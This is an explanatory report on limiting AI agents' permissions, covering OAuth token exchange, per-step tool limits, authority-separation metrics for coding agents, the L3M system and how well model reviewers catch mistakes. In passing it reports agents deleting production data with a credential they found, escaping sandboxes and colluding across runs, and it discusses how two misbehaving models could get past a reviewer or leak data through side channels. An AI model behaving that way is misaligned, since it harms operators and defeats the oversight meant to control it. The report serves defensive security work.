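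To stop the deletion itself, the broker has to refuse the request. Kenney and colleagues recommend that ordinary software check the address, method and contents of each request, and that a person approve deletions, transfers and publication. Someone has to write these rules in advance, as with Dhuri's filter. Some services accept every kind of request at one address, so the broker has to examine the contents to tell reading from deleting.

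Brokers also share the gateway's drawback of storing many keys together. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 case in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for the apps it hosts. It advised affected users to replace those secrets.

### Acting for a user and acting as the user

Many services let a user authorise an app without giving it a password. Under OAuth, the usual standard for this, an authorisation server issues the app a token with a list of permissions, and the service accepts the token in place of a login. An agent can use such a token too. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. A short lifetime does little to prevent misuse by the agent itself, because an agent can do damage within seconds, as it did in the deletion at PocketOS.

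*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways a token can represent an agent acting for a user, called impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the token names only the user, so the service cannot distinguish the agent from the user. Under delegation, the token names both, so the service can identify the agent and the user it is acting for.

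Impersonation is easier to set up because existing services already accept users' tokens. But a service that can't distinguish the agent from the user can't give the agent fewer permissions than the user has, and its log attributes the agent's actions to the user.

### How token exchange works

Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits its next call. Suppose a maintainer asks an orchestrator to fix a bug, and the orchestrator starts a sub-agent to write the code.

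1. The maintainer logs in, and the orchestrator receives a token that identifies the maintainer.
2. The orchestrator sends this token to the authorisation server, together with a second token that identifies the orchestrator. It also states which service it wants to call and which permissions it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens against its policy and issues a new one, which names the maintainer as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor.
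4. The sub-agent repeats the exchange with the new token and its own. The server makes the sub-agent the current actor and records the orchestrator as an earlier one.

In simplified form, the sub-agent's token might contain:

```
subject:        maintainer
actor:          sub-agent
earlier actor:  orchestrator
for service:    code host
permissions:    read code, push to a work branch
expires:        in one minute
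```

Delegation requires the agent's own token in the second step. If the orchestrator sends only the maintainer's token, it can get at most a token for impersonating the maintainer. The maintainer's token can also name the agent that may act for the maintainer, so that the server can refuse an exchange by any other agent.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (Jones et al.) doesn't require the new token to have fewer permissions than the old one, so whoever runs the server decides. The operator may also let the server accept exchanges without checking who is asking, in which case anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. An exchange normally leaves the original token valid, so the orchestrator still has the maintainer's token after it obtains a narrower one.

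### The intersection rule

Red Hat, a software company, describes a demonstration with a strict rule for these permissions. An agent may do something only if the user and every agent in the chain may do it. If the user has permissions U and the agents have permissions A₁ to Aₙ, then

Effective permissions = U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

In Red Hat's example, a user named Bob can read Finance and Admin documents, and a summarising agent can read Finance and Engineering documents. When Bob uses the agent, it can read only Finance and public documents. Of the demonstration's five documents, Bob can open three directly but only two through the agent, one Finance and one public.

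The same rule applied to the maintainer's bug fix gives the sub-agent two permissions:

| Permission | Maintainer | Orchestrator | Sub-agent | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read bug reports | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Push to a work branch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a release | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read private test data | No | No | Yes | No |

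Adding another agent to the chain can remove permissions but cannot add any. The maintainer can publish releases, but the orchestrator cannot, so nothing the orchestrator starts can publish either. The sub-agent has permission to read test data for other jobs, but it cannot use that permission for a maintainer who lacks it.

Red Hat's demonstration applies the rule when a request arrives, by looking up everyone named in the token. This conflicts with RFC 8693, under which a service must decide access from the subject and the current actor and treat earlier actors as "informational only". (Red Hat's sample tokens also put the agent where the standard puts the user.) A company can follow both by having the authorisation server apply the rule at every exchange. If Tₖ is the set of permissions in the token after k exchanges, then

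T₀ = U

Tₖ = Tₖ₋₁ ∩ Aₖ

The last token then already contains the full intersection, and the receiving service doesn't need to know about earlier agents.

This is feasible when one authorisation server covers the whole chain, but chains that cross between companies are less settled. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain over several exchanges. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent agents that act for users across different kinds of token. Both are drafts that propose remedies.

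The rule also requires a user, and Red Hat's system refuses any agent request without one. A nightly release job has no user, so a company would have to create an account to take the user's place and decide what that account may do.

### How one forwarded token undoes the rule

Now suppose that the orchestrator skips the second exchange and puts the maintainer's original token in the sub-agent's environment. This saves a step, and the pipeline still works. But the sub-agent can use the token at any service that accepts it, and each service treats its requests as the maintainer's, so no service applies the limits set for the orchestrator or the sub-agent. If the code host accepts the token, the sub-agent has all four of the maintainer's permissions, including publishing.

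Any other agent that receives the token gets the same permissions. If the sub-agent publishes a bad release, the log will list the maintainer as the publisher.

One defence is to make each token valid for a single service. If the maintainer's token is valid only at the orchestrator, a code host that checks this will reject it. Another is to tie a token to a private key that its holder must use to sign each request, which stops a thief who has only the token. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested this with eight cases, including a stolen token without its key and a repeated request, and all eight gave the intended result. However, an orchestrator with the key could still sign requests for the sub-agent.

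The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tool servers, now forbids a tool server from passing an agent's token on to another service. Its rules of 28 July 2026, set out in *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), also require the server to reject any token that the issuer didn't intend for it. A server that needs to call another service must use a separate token from that service's own authorisation server. Agents' software must state which server a token is for when requesting it.

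One reason for the ban, according to the protocol's security guide, is that the forwarded request appears in logs to come from someone else. A client that can use its token directly at the other service may also bypass the tool server's limits, such as a cap on requests. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one of them can use it at the others.

These rules would not prevent every mistake of this kind. The ban on forwarding applies to tool servers, so it doesn't cover an orchestrator that copies a user's token into a sub-agent's environment. A server that follows the rules can also become a confused deputy if its separate token grants too much access. AWS describes a gateway that uses a single role for all the services behind it. The gateway can pass on the user's identity so that those services can apply the user's limits, but each service has to enforce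 them itself.

### Permissions for each step

The intersection rule limits an agent to what the user and the agents are all allowed to do in general, which can be far more than one task requires. For example, when Bob asks for a summary of the quarterly report, the agent can read every Finance document.

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, narrow an agent's tools at every step. Before deployment, their system lists the agent's tools from its code, runs each one to find out what it does, and labels it as low or high risk. By default, tools that only read are low risk and tools that change something are high risk. During a task, the agent proposes its next calls, and a fixed rule decides which tools it gets:

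- If all the proposed tools are low risk, the agent gets every low-risk tool.
- If all of them are high risk, it gets only the ones it proposed.
- If the proposal mixes the two, it gets the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning.

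On AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL, Betser and colleagues report fewer successful attacks than with the benchmark's own defences, and more completed tasks than with an unprotected agent. They also report a better trade-off than CaMeL's, but they took the results for CaMeL and other recent defences from those systems' papers. Tasks took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much as with an unprotected agent.

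The fixed rule offers limited protection for high-risk steps because it gives the agent exactly the tools it asked for, leaving the second model to decide whether to allow the call. In tests, more attacks succeeded without that model. The second model's summary also draws on the results of earlier tool calls, which may contain text from an attacker. The system could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS if the second model had identified it as unnecessary for a task in staging. But the agent first searched files for a token, and the default labels classify reading a file as low risk.

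### Permissions for one exact operation

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that a list of permitted tools is the wrong kind of limit. If a user asks an agent to send Bob $100, OAuth can give the agent permission to make transfers, but usually without specifying the amount or recipient. Their system, PAuth, authorises the exact operation, in this case a $100 transfer to Bob.

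In the main example, the user writes that if the balance on a Citi credit card is over $1,000, the agent should pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. The user signs this text, and both banks receive it. Each bank's own language model translates the text into a short program, and ordinary software extracts from that program the call the bank should expect. Chase therefore expects a payment of a quarter of the Citi balance to the Citi card, and only if that balance is over $1,000.

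When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns a signed statement that the balance is $1,200. The agent passes this to Chase, which checks the signature, does the calculation and accepts a payment of $300. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks. Some of these calls changed an amount or recipient, and others used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition.

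| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Departures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to be specific | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

Unlike CaMeL, PAuth assumes that the agent may be malicious, so it also applies to a misbehaving model. The agent cannot change a signed balance or a bank's expectation, but the services' own models have to translate the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would almost always block a legitimate call, since it is unlikely to match a harmful call by chance. That seems right for random errors, but if the agent and the service use copies of the same model, they may misread the task in the same way, and the wrong call would then match.

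Under PAuth, each service also needs a language model and receives the full text of the task, including parts that concern other services. Translating the task cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038, depending on the model, and each service bears that cost separately.

### Deciding what a task needs

The difference between 71 and 100 tasks comes from the wording of the requests. One original request was to "check and update my rent payment for the next month", which doesn't give the new rent, and the rewritten version specifies 1,200. Another asked the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" on Slack, and the rewritten version names the two channels. These users wanted the agent to look up the details, but PAuth can authorise an exact operation only after someone has looked them up.

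Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent fill in the details, highlight them and ask the user to confirm the new text. If the agent took an email address from a file an attacker had edited, the protection depends on the user noticing that the highlighted address is wrong. Since users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, many would probably miss it.

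Bug fixing is harder still, because the user can't list the files to change until someone has found the cause. A service could expect a push to a work branch, but the agent would have to supply the contents. PAuth could therefore probably restrict the agent to that branch, but not control what it writes there.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* avoids the problem by having people list the allowed actions and resources for each test task. This makes its tokens task-specific, but the experiment tests only whether the service enforces a correct list, not whether anyone can produce one. Writing the list by hand is practical for a release stage, but not for an assistant that receives a new request every few minutes.

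Narrow permissions for each call also don't limit an agent's total access. An agent allowed to read one customer's record per task could read a thousand records over a thousand tasks. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such accumulated access as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents, along with enforcement at the moment of each call.

### What current guidance asks for

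In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends that each agent have its own identity, a named human owner and a written purpose. The identity should stay the same, but extra permissions should last only as long as the work that needs them. Reading and writing should use different roles, and deletions, exports and permission changes should need further approval. Every service should check permissions itself instead of relying on the orchestrator, which would help with forwarded tokens and with brokers that grant requests too readily.

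Microsoft also warns that roles that are reasonable individually can together allow something harmful, and it asks companies to analyse them in combination. It recommends that companies practise disabling an agent and replacing its credentials. Cline and LiteLLM might have found their unrevoked keys sooner if they had rehearsed this. AWS warns against the common habit of giving an agent more permissions whenever it gets an access error, without checking whether the agent needed the access.

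Guidance from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 recommends similar measures but ties permissions more closely to the task. Developers should set permissions for the current task rather than for the agent's lasting identity, and an agent should need explicit authorisation for anything outside that task. Credentials should identify both the agent and the person it acts for, and the agent should not be able to transfer them. Cloud providers should bind credentials to the environment where the agent runs, so that a stolen credential is useless elsewhere.

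Least privilege for agents is still mostly a recommendation rather than a legal requirement. Neither Microsoft nor the Singapore guidance explains how to work out which privileges an unfamiliar task needs. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends the cruder rule that agents should never use administrator privileges. A company can follow that rule without analysing any task, and it would have ruled out the organisation owner's token that LiteLLM gave its agent platform.

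## Measuring and enforcing a division of duties

Microsoft advises analysing roles in combination, and Chen and colleagues published a method for doing so in September 2026. They listed 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deploying a program, and worked out which people and models could cause each one, alone or together. They then used the list to compare three coding agents.

### Counting who has to take part

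The method counts principals, which are people or models that each hold authority and make their own contribution. A user who approves requests is one principal, the model that carries them out is another, and a model that reviews them is a third. Sandboxes and other ordinary software do not count because their rules are part of the system's configuration.

An outcome is a result, such as the deletion of a particular file, and it doesn't matter which tool produces it. For each outcome, the method looks for minimal sufficient coalitions. These are groups of principals that can bring about the outcome together but could not do so if any member were missing. If H(x) is the collection of such groups for outcome x, in every state the configuration allows, then the number of principals that x requires is the size of the smallest group:

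m(x) = min |S|, for S in H(x)

If the list has N outcomes and the system can bring about K of them, then

System authority = K / N

Authority separation = (sum of m(x) over those K outcomes) / K

Each principal p also gets a score. If d(p, x) is the size of the smallest group in H(x) that includes p, then

Principal authority of p = (sum of 1/d(p, x) over all outcomes) / N

A principal therefore scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, ½ for one it can bring about only with a partner, and 0 for one it cannot help bring about.

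Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that may owe a client compensation. In version A, the case handler has no access to payments. In version B, the handler can pay directly, and in version C, a payment reviewer must approve the payment. The payment is the only outcome in their example. The table adds a second, reading the client's file, which the handler can do alone in every version.

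| Design | System authority | Authority separation | Principal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: handler cannot pay | 0.5 | 1 | Handler 0.5 |
| B: handler pays directly | 1 | 1 | Handler 1 |
| B with a second, identical handler | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| C: reviewer must approve payments | 1 | 1.5 | Handler 0.75, reviewer 0.25 |

The bank can do more in B than in A. In C it can do the same things as in B, but a payment now requires two principals. The second handler also brings the number of principals to two, but either handler can pay alone, which Chen and colleagues call authority replication.

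### Three coding agents compared

The comparison covered 13 configurations of OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Chen and colleagues read the source code of pinned versions from August 2026 and carried out the operations in test environments with fake credentials. They supplied the approvals themselves, so the figures show when a system requires a reviewer's consent, but not how well reviewers decide.

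| Configuration | Possible outcomes, of 599 | One principal is enough | Two needed | Three needed | Authority separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, model approves | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
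| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |

The names of the modes are poor guides to these numbers. Codex's Full Access mode adds only two possible outcomes, but it raises the share that the agent can bring about alone from 53% to 100%. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the ordinary file editor but leaves the agent a shell, so it allows exactly the same outcomes as Build mode. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

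Adding a model as reviewer to Gemini CLI raises authority separation by almost one in both Default and Yolo modes. The reviewer does not change which outcomes are possible. Every outcome gains a principal except the 11 that finish before the request reaches the reviewer.

Codex's model reviewer has read-only access to files, but it can bring about 134 of the outcomes without the main agent. Of these, 104 are reads. Most of the other 30 change things that file permissions don't cover, such as the settings of a running shell or a transaction on an open database connection. A reviewer that can act alone holds replicated authority over those outcomes, as well as serving as a check on others.

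Helper agents often duplicate authority too. A Codex agent gives any agent it starts the same permissions, so both score 0.764 in the modes with approval. OpenCode's code-search helper, Explore, can bring about all 537 outcomes on its own. Gemini's equivalent has no shell and scores only 0.115.

Requiring approval for a dangerous command doesn't always mean that another principal must consent to the action. Codex and OpenCode check for certain deletion commands, but an agent can make the same deletion in ways the checks don't recognise. In Codex, the sandbox still blocks deletions outside the project folder, so those need a reviewer's consent whatever form the command takes. OpenCode has no such sandbox, so its agent can make those deletions alone by using a command the checks don't recognise.

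If Chen and colleagues missed a way of bringing about an outcome, the real separation could be lower than they report. They also weight all 599 outcomes equally, so a configuration could get a high average even if a single agent could cause a disastrous outcome alone. For a particular pipeline, m(x) for the worst few outcomes is more useful than the average.

### Grants and human approvals in L3M

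*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system from Amazon built to divide duties. The system runs agents, stores their work and permissions in Git, and controls every tool call. Its main rule is that no party able to prepare an action may also authorise it. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about the code.

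Each agent has a grant, which is a record of what it may do and which it cannot edit. A human issues the first grant. To start a child agent, an agent requests a grant for the child, and L3M refuses the whole request if it includes anything the parent's grant lacks. An agent can therefore pass on some or all of its authority but cannot add to its own.

Budgets work similarly. A parent with 100 model calls left can lend 40 to one child and 30 to another, keeping 30 for itself. L3M rejects any loan larger than what remains.

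When an agent starts, L3M turns the agent's grant into tokens, one for each kind of access, and offers the model only the tools those tokens cover. A network token also lists the sites the agent may contact. The agent at PocketOS had a tool for reading files and found a credential in one. Under L3M, it would still have needed a tool and a network token to use that credential at Railway.

L3M reserves some approvals for humans. An agent can edit a Makefile, a file of build commands, but L3M runs it only after a human has approved it. L3M stores the approval as a hash, a fingerprint computed from the exact contents of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. Any later edit to these files changes the hash and cancels the approval. Agents cannot write to where L3M stores these hashes, whereas the thief at LiteLLM could use the owner's token to switch off the approval rules.

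For other risky actions, an agent can act without review if L3M can undo the action or if a token limits where its effects can go. Otherwise, a reviewer model with no tools reads the proposed call and the agent's reason for it, and judges whether the call is safe. If it is judged safe, the agent can proceed. If not, the agent can choose another method, withdraw the call, or argue back. A human decides only if the agent and reviewer still disagree.

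### A build divided between two agents

L3M's staged build applies the same rule to code. Building a program usually means downloading packages, compiling the source and running the result. An agent that does all three can download something harmful, hide it in the program and run it. L3M divides the work into three stages and assigns them to two agents.

1. The builder fetches packages. This stage can reach the internet but sees only the public list of packages required, not the company's source code.
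2. The builder compiles the program. This stage can read the source but has no internet access.
3. A second agent, the runner, executes the result without internet access. It can write only to a new, empty folder.

The parent agent gives the runner the hash of the finished program, so the runner can execute only that program. If an attacker takes over the builder, the code it produces has no effect until someone passes it to the runner, and an attacker who takes over the runner cannot change the program.

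The hash proves only that the runner has the program the builder made. If the builder put harmful code in that program, the runner will execute it, within the runner's restrictions. Compiling can also execute code, so the second stage needs its own sandbox. The pattern doesn't cover publishing, because a release needs internet access, which the last two stages lack. The natural extension would probably be a separate release agent allowed to send one approved file to one registry.

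A child agent's permissions cannot exceed its parent's, so an agent that creates both a builder and a runner must hold the permissions of both. By Chen and colleagues' count, the smallest group that can write a program and run it is then the parent alone. To keep any one agent from holding both sets of permissions, a human would have to grant them directly to the builder and the runner.

The version for Lean programs has another weakness. To run a compiled program, an agent needs L3M's broadest grant, which also allows commands outside any sandbox. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with this grant could rewrite its own permissions with one such command, and that only the review could prevent it. The version that uses containers does not need this grant.

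### What L3M's proofs and tests cover

Lean has checked proofs that a new child's grant lies within its parent's, that no agent can grant itself anything, and that, by default, a call L3M can neither undo nor limit always gets a review. Because these proofs are about code that L3M runs, they are stronger evidence than a test with a few attacks. But they cover individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks work together, but have not proved it for the whole system.

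An agent can also have access that its parent lacks, because its grandparent can grant it that access later. Grants issued by agents still keep every descendant within the first agent's grant, except for access to its ancestors' own branches and mail. A human can grant more at any time.

The proofs also assume that Lean's compiler, the Linux kernel and several other programs work correctly. For the staged build, Eisenach and colleagues assume that the container software enforces the plan it receives. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in software of this kind, so for a capable model these assumptions matter as much as the proofs.

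The experiments measured the drawbacks of the restrictions, not the security they provide. Claude Opus 5 made three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

| System | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with a shell and review, disagreements rejected | 43.2% |
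| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |

Eisenach and colleagues write that L3M achieves about two thirds as much without a shell as with one. That is right for the number of tasks solved at least once, but only 18 attempts succeeded without a shell, compared with 34 with one. They also attribute the gap between L3M and Claude Code to a lack of tuning, which is plausible but untested.

Review made little difference to the number of tasks solved but required about 85% more model calls. The reviewer and the agent agreed so often that only 2.4% of the reviewed calls would have gone to a human. Such a low rate would save people a lot of work, but it doesn't show that the reviewer would stop a harmful call, because the experiment included no attacks or deliberately misbehaving agents.

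### When two participants fail together

Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock works because one deception is unlikely to fool both keyholders. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate principal and acknowledge that this ignores how independent or diligent the reviewer is. By default, L3M's reviewer is a smaller model if the user has configured one, and otherwise the agent's own model. In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed Claude Opus 5.

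Suppose that an agent and its reviewer each make a mistake with probability p, and that their mistakes have a correlation ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The chance that both are wrong about the same case is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 8% and independent mistakes, the chance of an uncaught mistake is 0.64%. With a correlation of ρ = 0.56, it is 4.8%, more than seven times as high. If the mistakes coincide completely, the reviewer catches nothing and the chance stays at 8%.

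The value 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.56. To express the loss, Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for how many independent judges a group of n is worth:

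Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three models' votes contain as much information as the votes of 1.4 independent judges, and the votes of two models with the same correlation contain as much as those of about 1.3. These figures don't directly give the chance that a harmful action gets through.

Using models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It fell to 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A company may therefore have to accept a less accurate reviewer to get one that makes different mistakes.

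Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models from the same company were somewhat more likely to make the same mistakes. They analysed multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Being from the same company raised the rate by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one, which is small compared with the similarity among all models. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns of correlated failures when models oversee other models.

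A second model can still help against honest mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same program separately and often failed on the same inputs. They tested 48 programs written by coding agents on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Even so, taking the majority result of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. If an agent and its reviewer work from the same ambiguous instruction, choosing models from different companies may not help much.

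### How much a model reviewer adds

A reviewer also has to be able to tell correct work from incorrect work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models each review 2,180 finished pieces of code written by the same ten models. Half of the pieces were wrong. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code.

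The authors had missed these subtle errors themselves, and a reviewer would probably recognise the deletion of a production database more easily. For code changes, though, requiring a lenient reviewer adds a full principal to Chen and colleagues' count, even though that reviewer stops fewer than a quarter of the bad changes.

Choosing a reviewer from another model family can make results worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had one model revise another's draft. When Claude Opus 4.7 revised its own drafts, it repaired three failing ones and broke three working ones. GPT-5.5 also repaired three of Claude's drafts, but it broke 13. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's drafts and broke five. Claude, the stronger model, was the better reviewer of the other's work, and using a different family did not make up for a weaker reviewer.

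A reviewer from another model family can also raise false alarms of its own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examined 1,995 false alarms from such reviewers and used a keyword search to attribute 9.4% of them to the reviewer's training. In most of these cases, the reviewer treated a real tool or feature as nonexistent.

The information available to a reviewer may matter more than the choice of reviewer model. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested agents that proposed actions such as restarting a job or changing access rights. Each action had to pass two checks. The agent's information was sometimes out of date, for example because someone had since revoked an approval. The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that passed both checks.

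| | Both checks use the same data source | One check uses an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the model reduced wrong approvals by about 11 percentage points, and changing the source reduced them by about 40. The checks used small models with around four billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not carry over to stronger models. The benefit of an independent source also did not reappear in a test with financial documents. The reason for the benefit should still apply to stronger models, because if both checks read the same outdated record, a better model cannot detect the error.

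L3M's reviewer is weak here because it sees only the proposed call and the agent's written reason for it. At PocketOS, the agent believed that the volume belonged to staging. A reviewer that read only this explanation might well have approved the deletion. If it could also have queried Railway for the volume's contents, it would have had a chance to stop the deletion.

Even correct information can become outdated between the check and the action. Zheng and colleagues also tested ordinary code that checked every condition in the same database transaction as the change. It allowed no unsafe action in 216 trials. L3M's hashes protect files similarly, because any change to a file after approval cancels the approval.

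### When two models misbehave together

All these studies measured unintentional mistakes, but misbehaving models may also cooperate with one another, as OpenAI's agents did across runs that were supposed to be isolated. To guard against this, it seems safest to count two copies of a model as one principal, and to be similarly cautious about two models from the same family, since they may share much of their training.

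This changes Chen and colleagues' results considerably:

| Configuration | Authority separation as published | If the agent and its model reviewer count as one |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 1.467 | 1.467 |
| Codex, model approves | 1.467 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 2.837 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 1.993 | 1.013 |

Codex gets the same published score whether a person or a model approves. Under the stricter count, Codex with a model reviewer gets the same separation as Full Access. Neither count is right for every case, because the stricter one leaves out the honest mistakes a reviewer catches, and the published one is accurate only if a reviewer never sides with the agent.

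Some of L3M's divisions depend on the models' judgement much less than others.

| Division | What happens if both models want the same forbidden result |
|---|---|
| A model reviews risky calls | The reviewer approves, and the division gives no protection |
| A child's grant must lie within its parent's | The limit still holds, because ordinary code enforces it |
| One agent builds and another runs, in containers | They can run a harmful program, but without internet access |
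| A human approves the build commands | The limit still holds, unless the human approves harmful commands |
| One agent reads private data and another uses the internet | Private data can leave only through the messages between them |

Eisenach and colleagues analyze the last case mathematically. The private agent might send the other agent a question to research. If the private agent's messages have a fixed total length of k bytes, and the two agents share no other channel, everything the second agent sends to the internet can contain at most 8k bits of information about the private data. Because the second agent's only access to that data is through those messages, the limit holds however either model behaves.

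The condition about other channels is hard to meet because the timing and number of messages can also carry information, as can any file or service that both agents can reach. OpenAI's package registry was one such service. L3M does not yet enforce a limit on how much the private agent may send. A 100-byte limit would prevent a large codebase from leaking through one question, but many passwords and access tokens would still fit.
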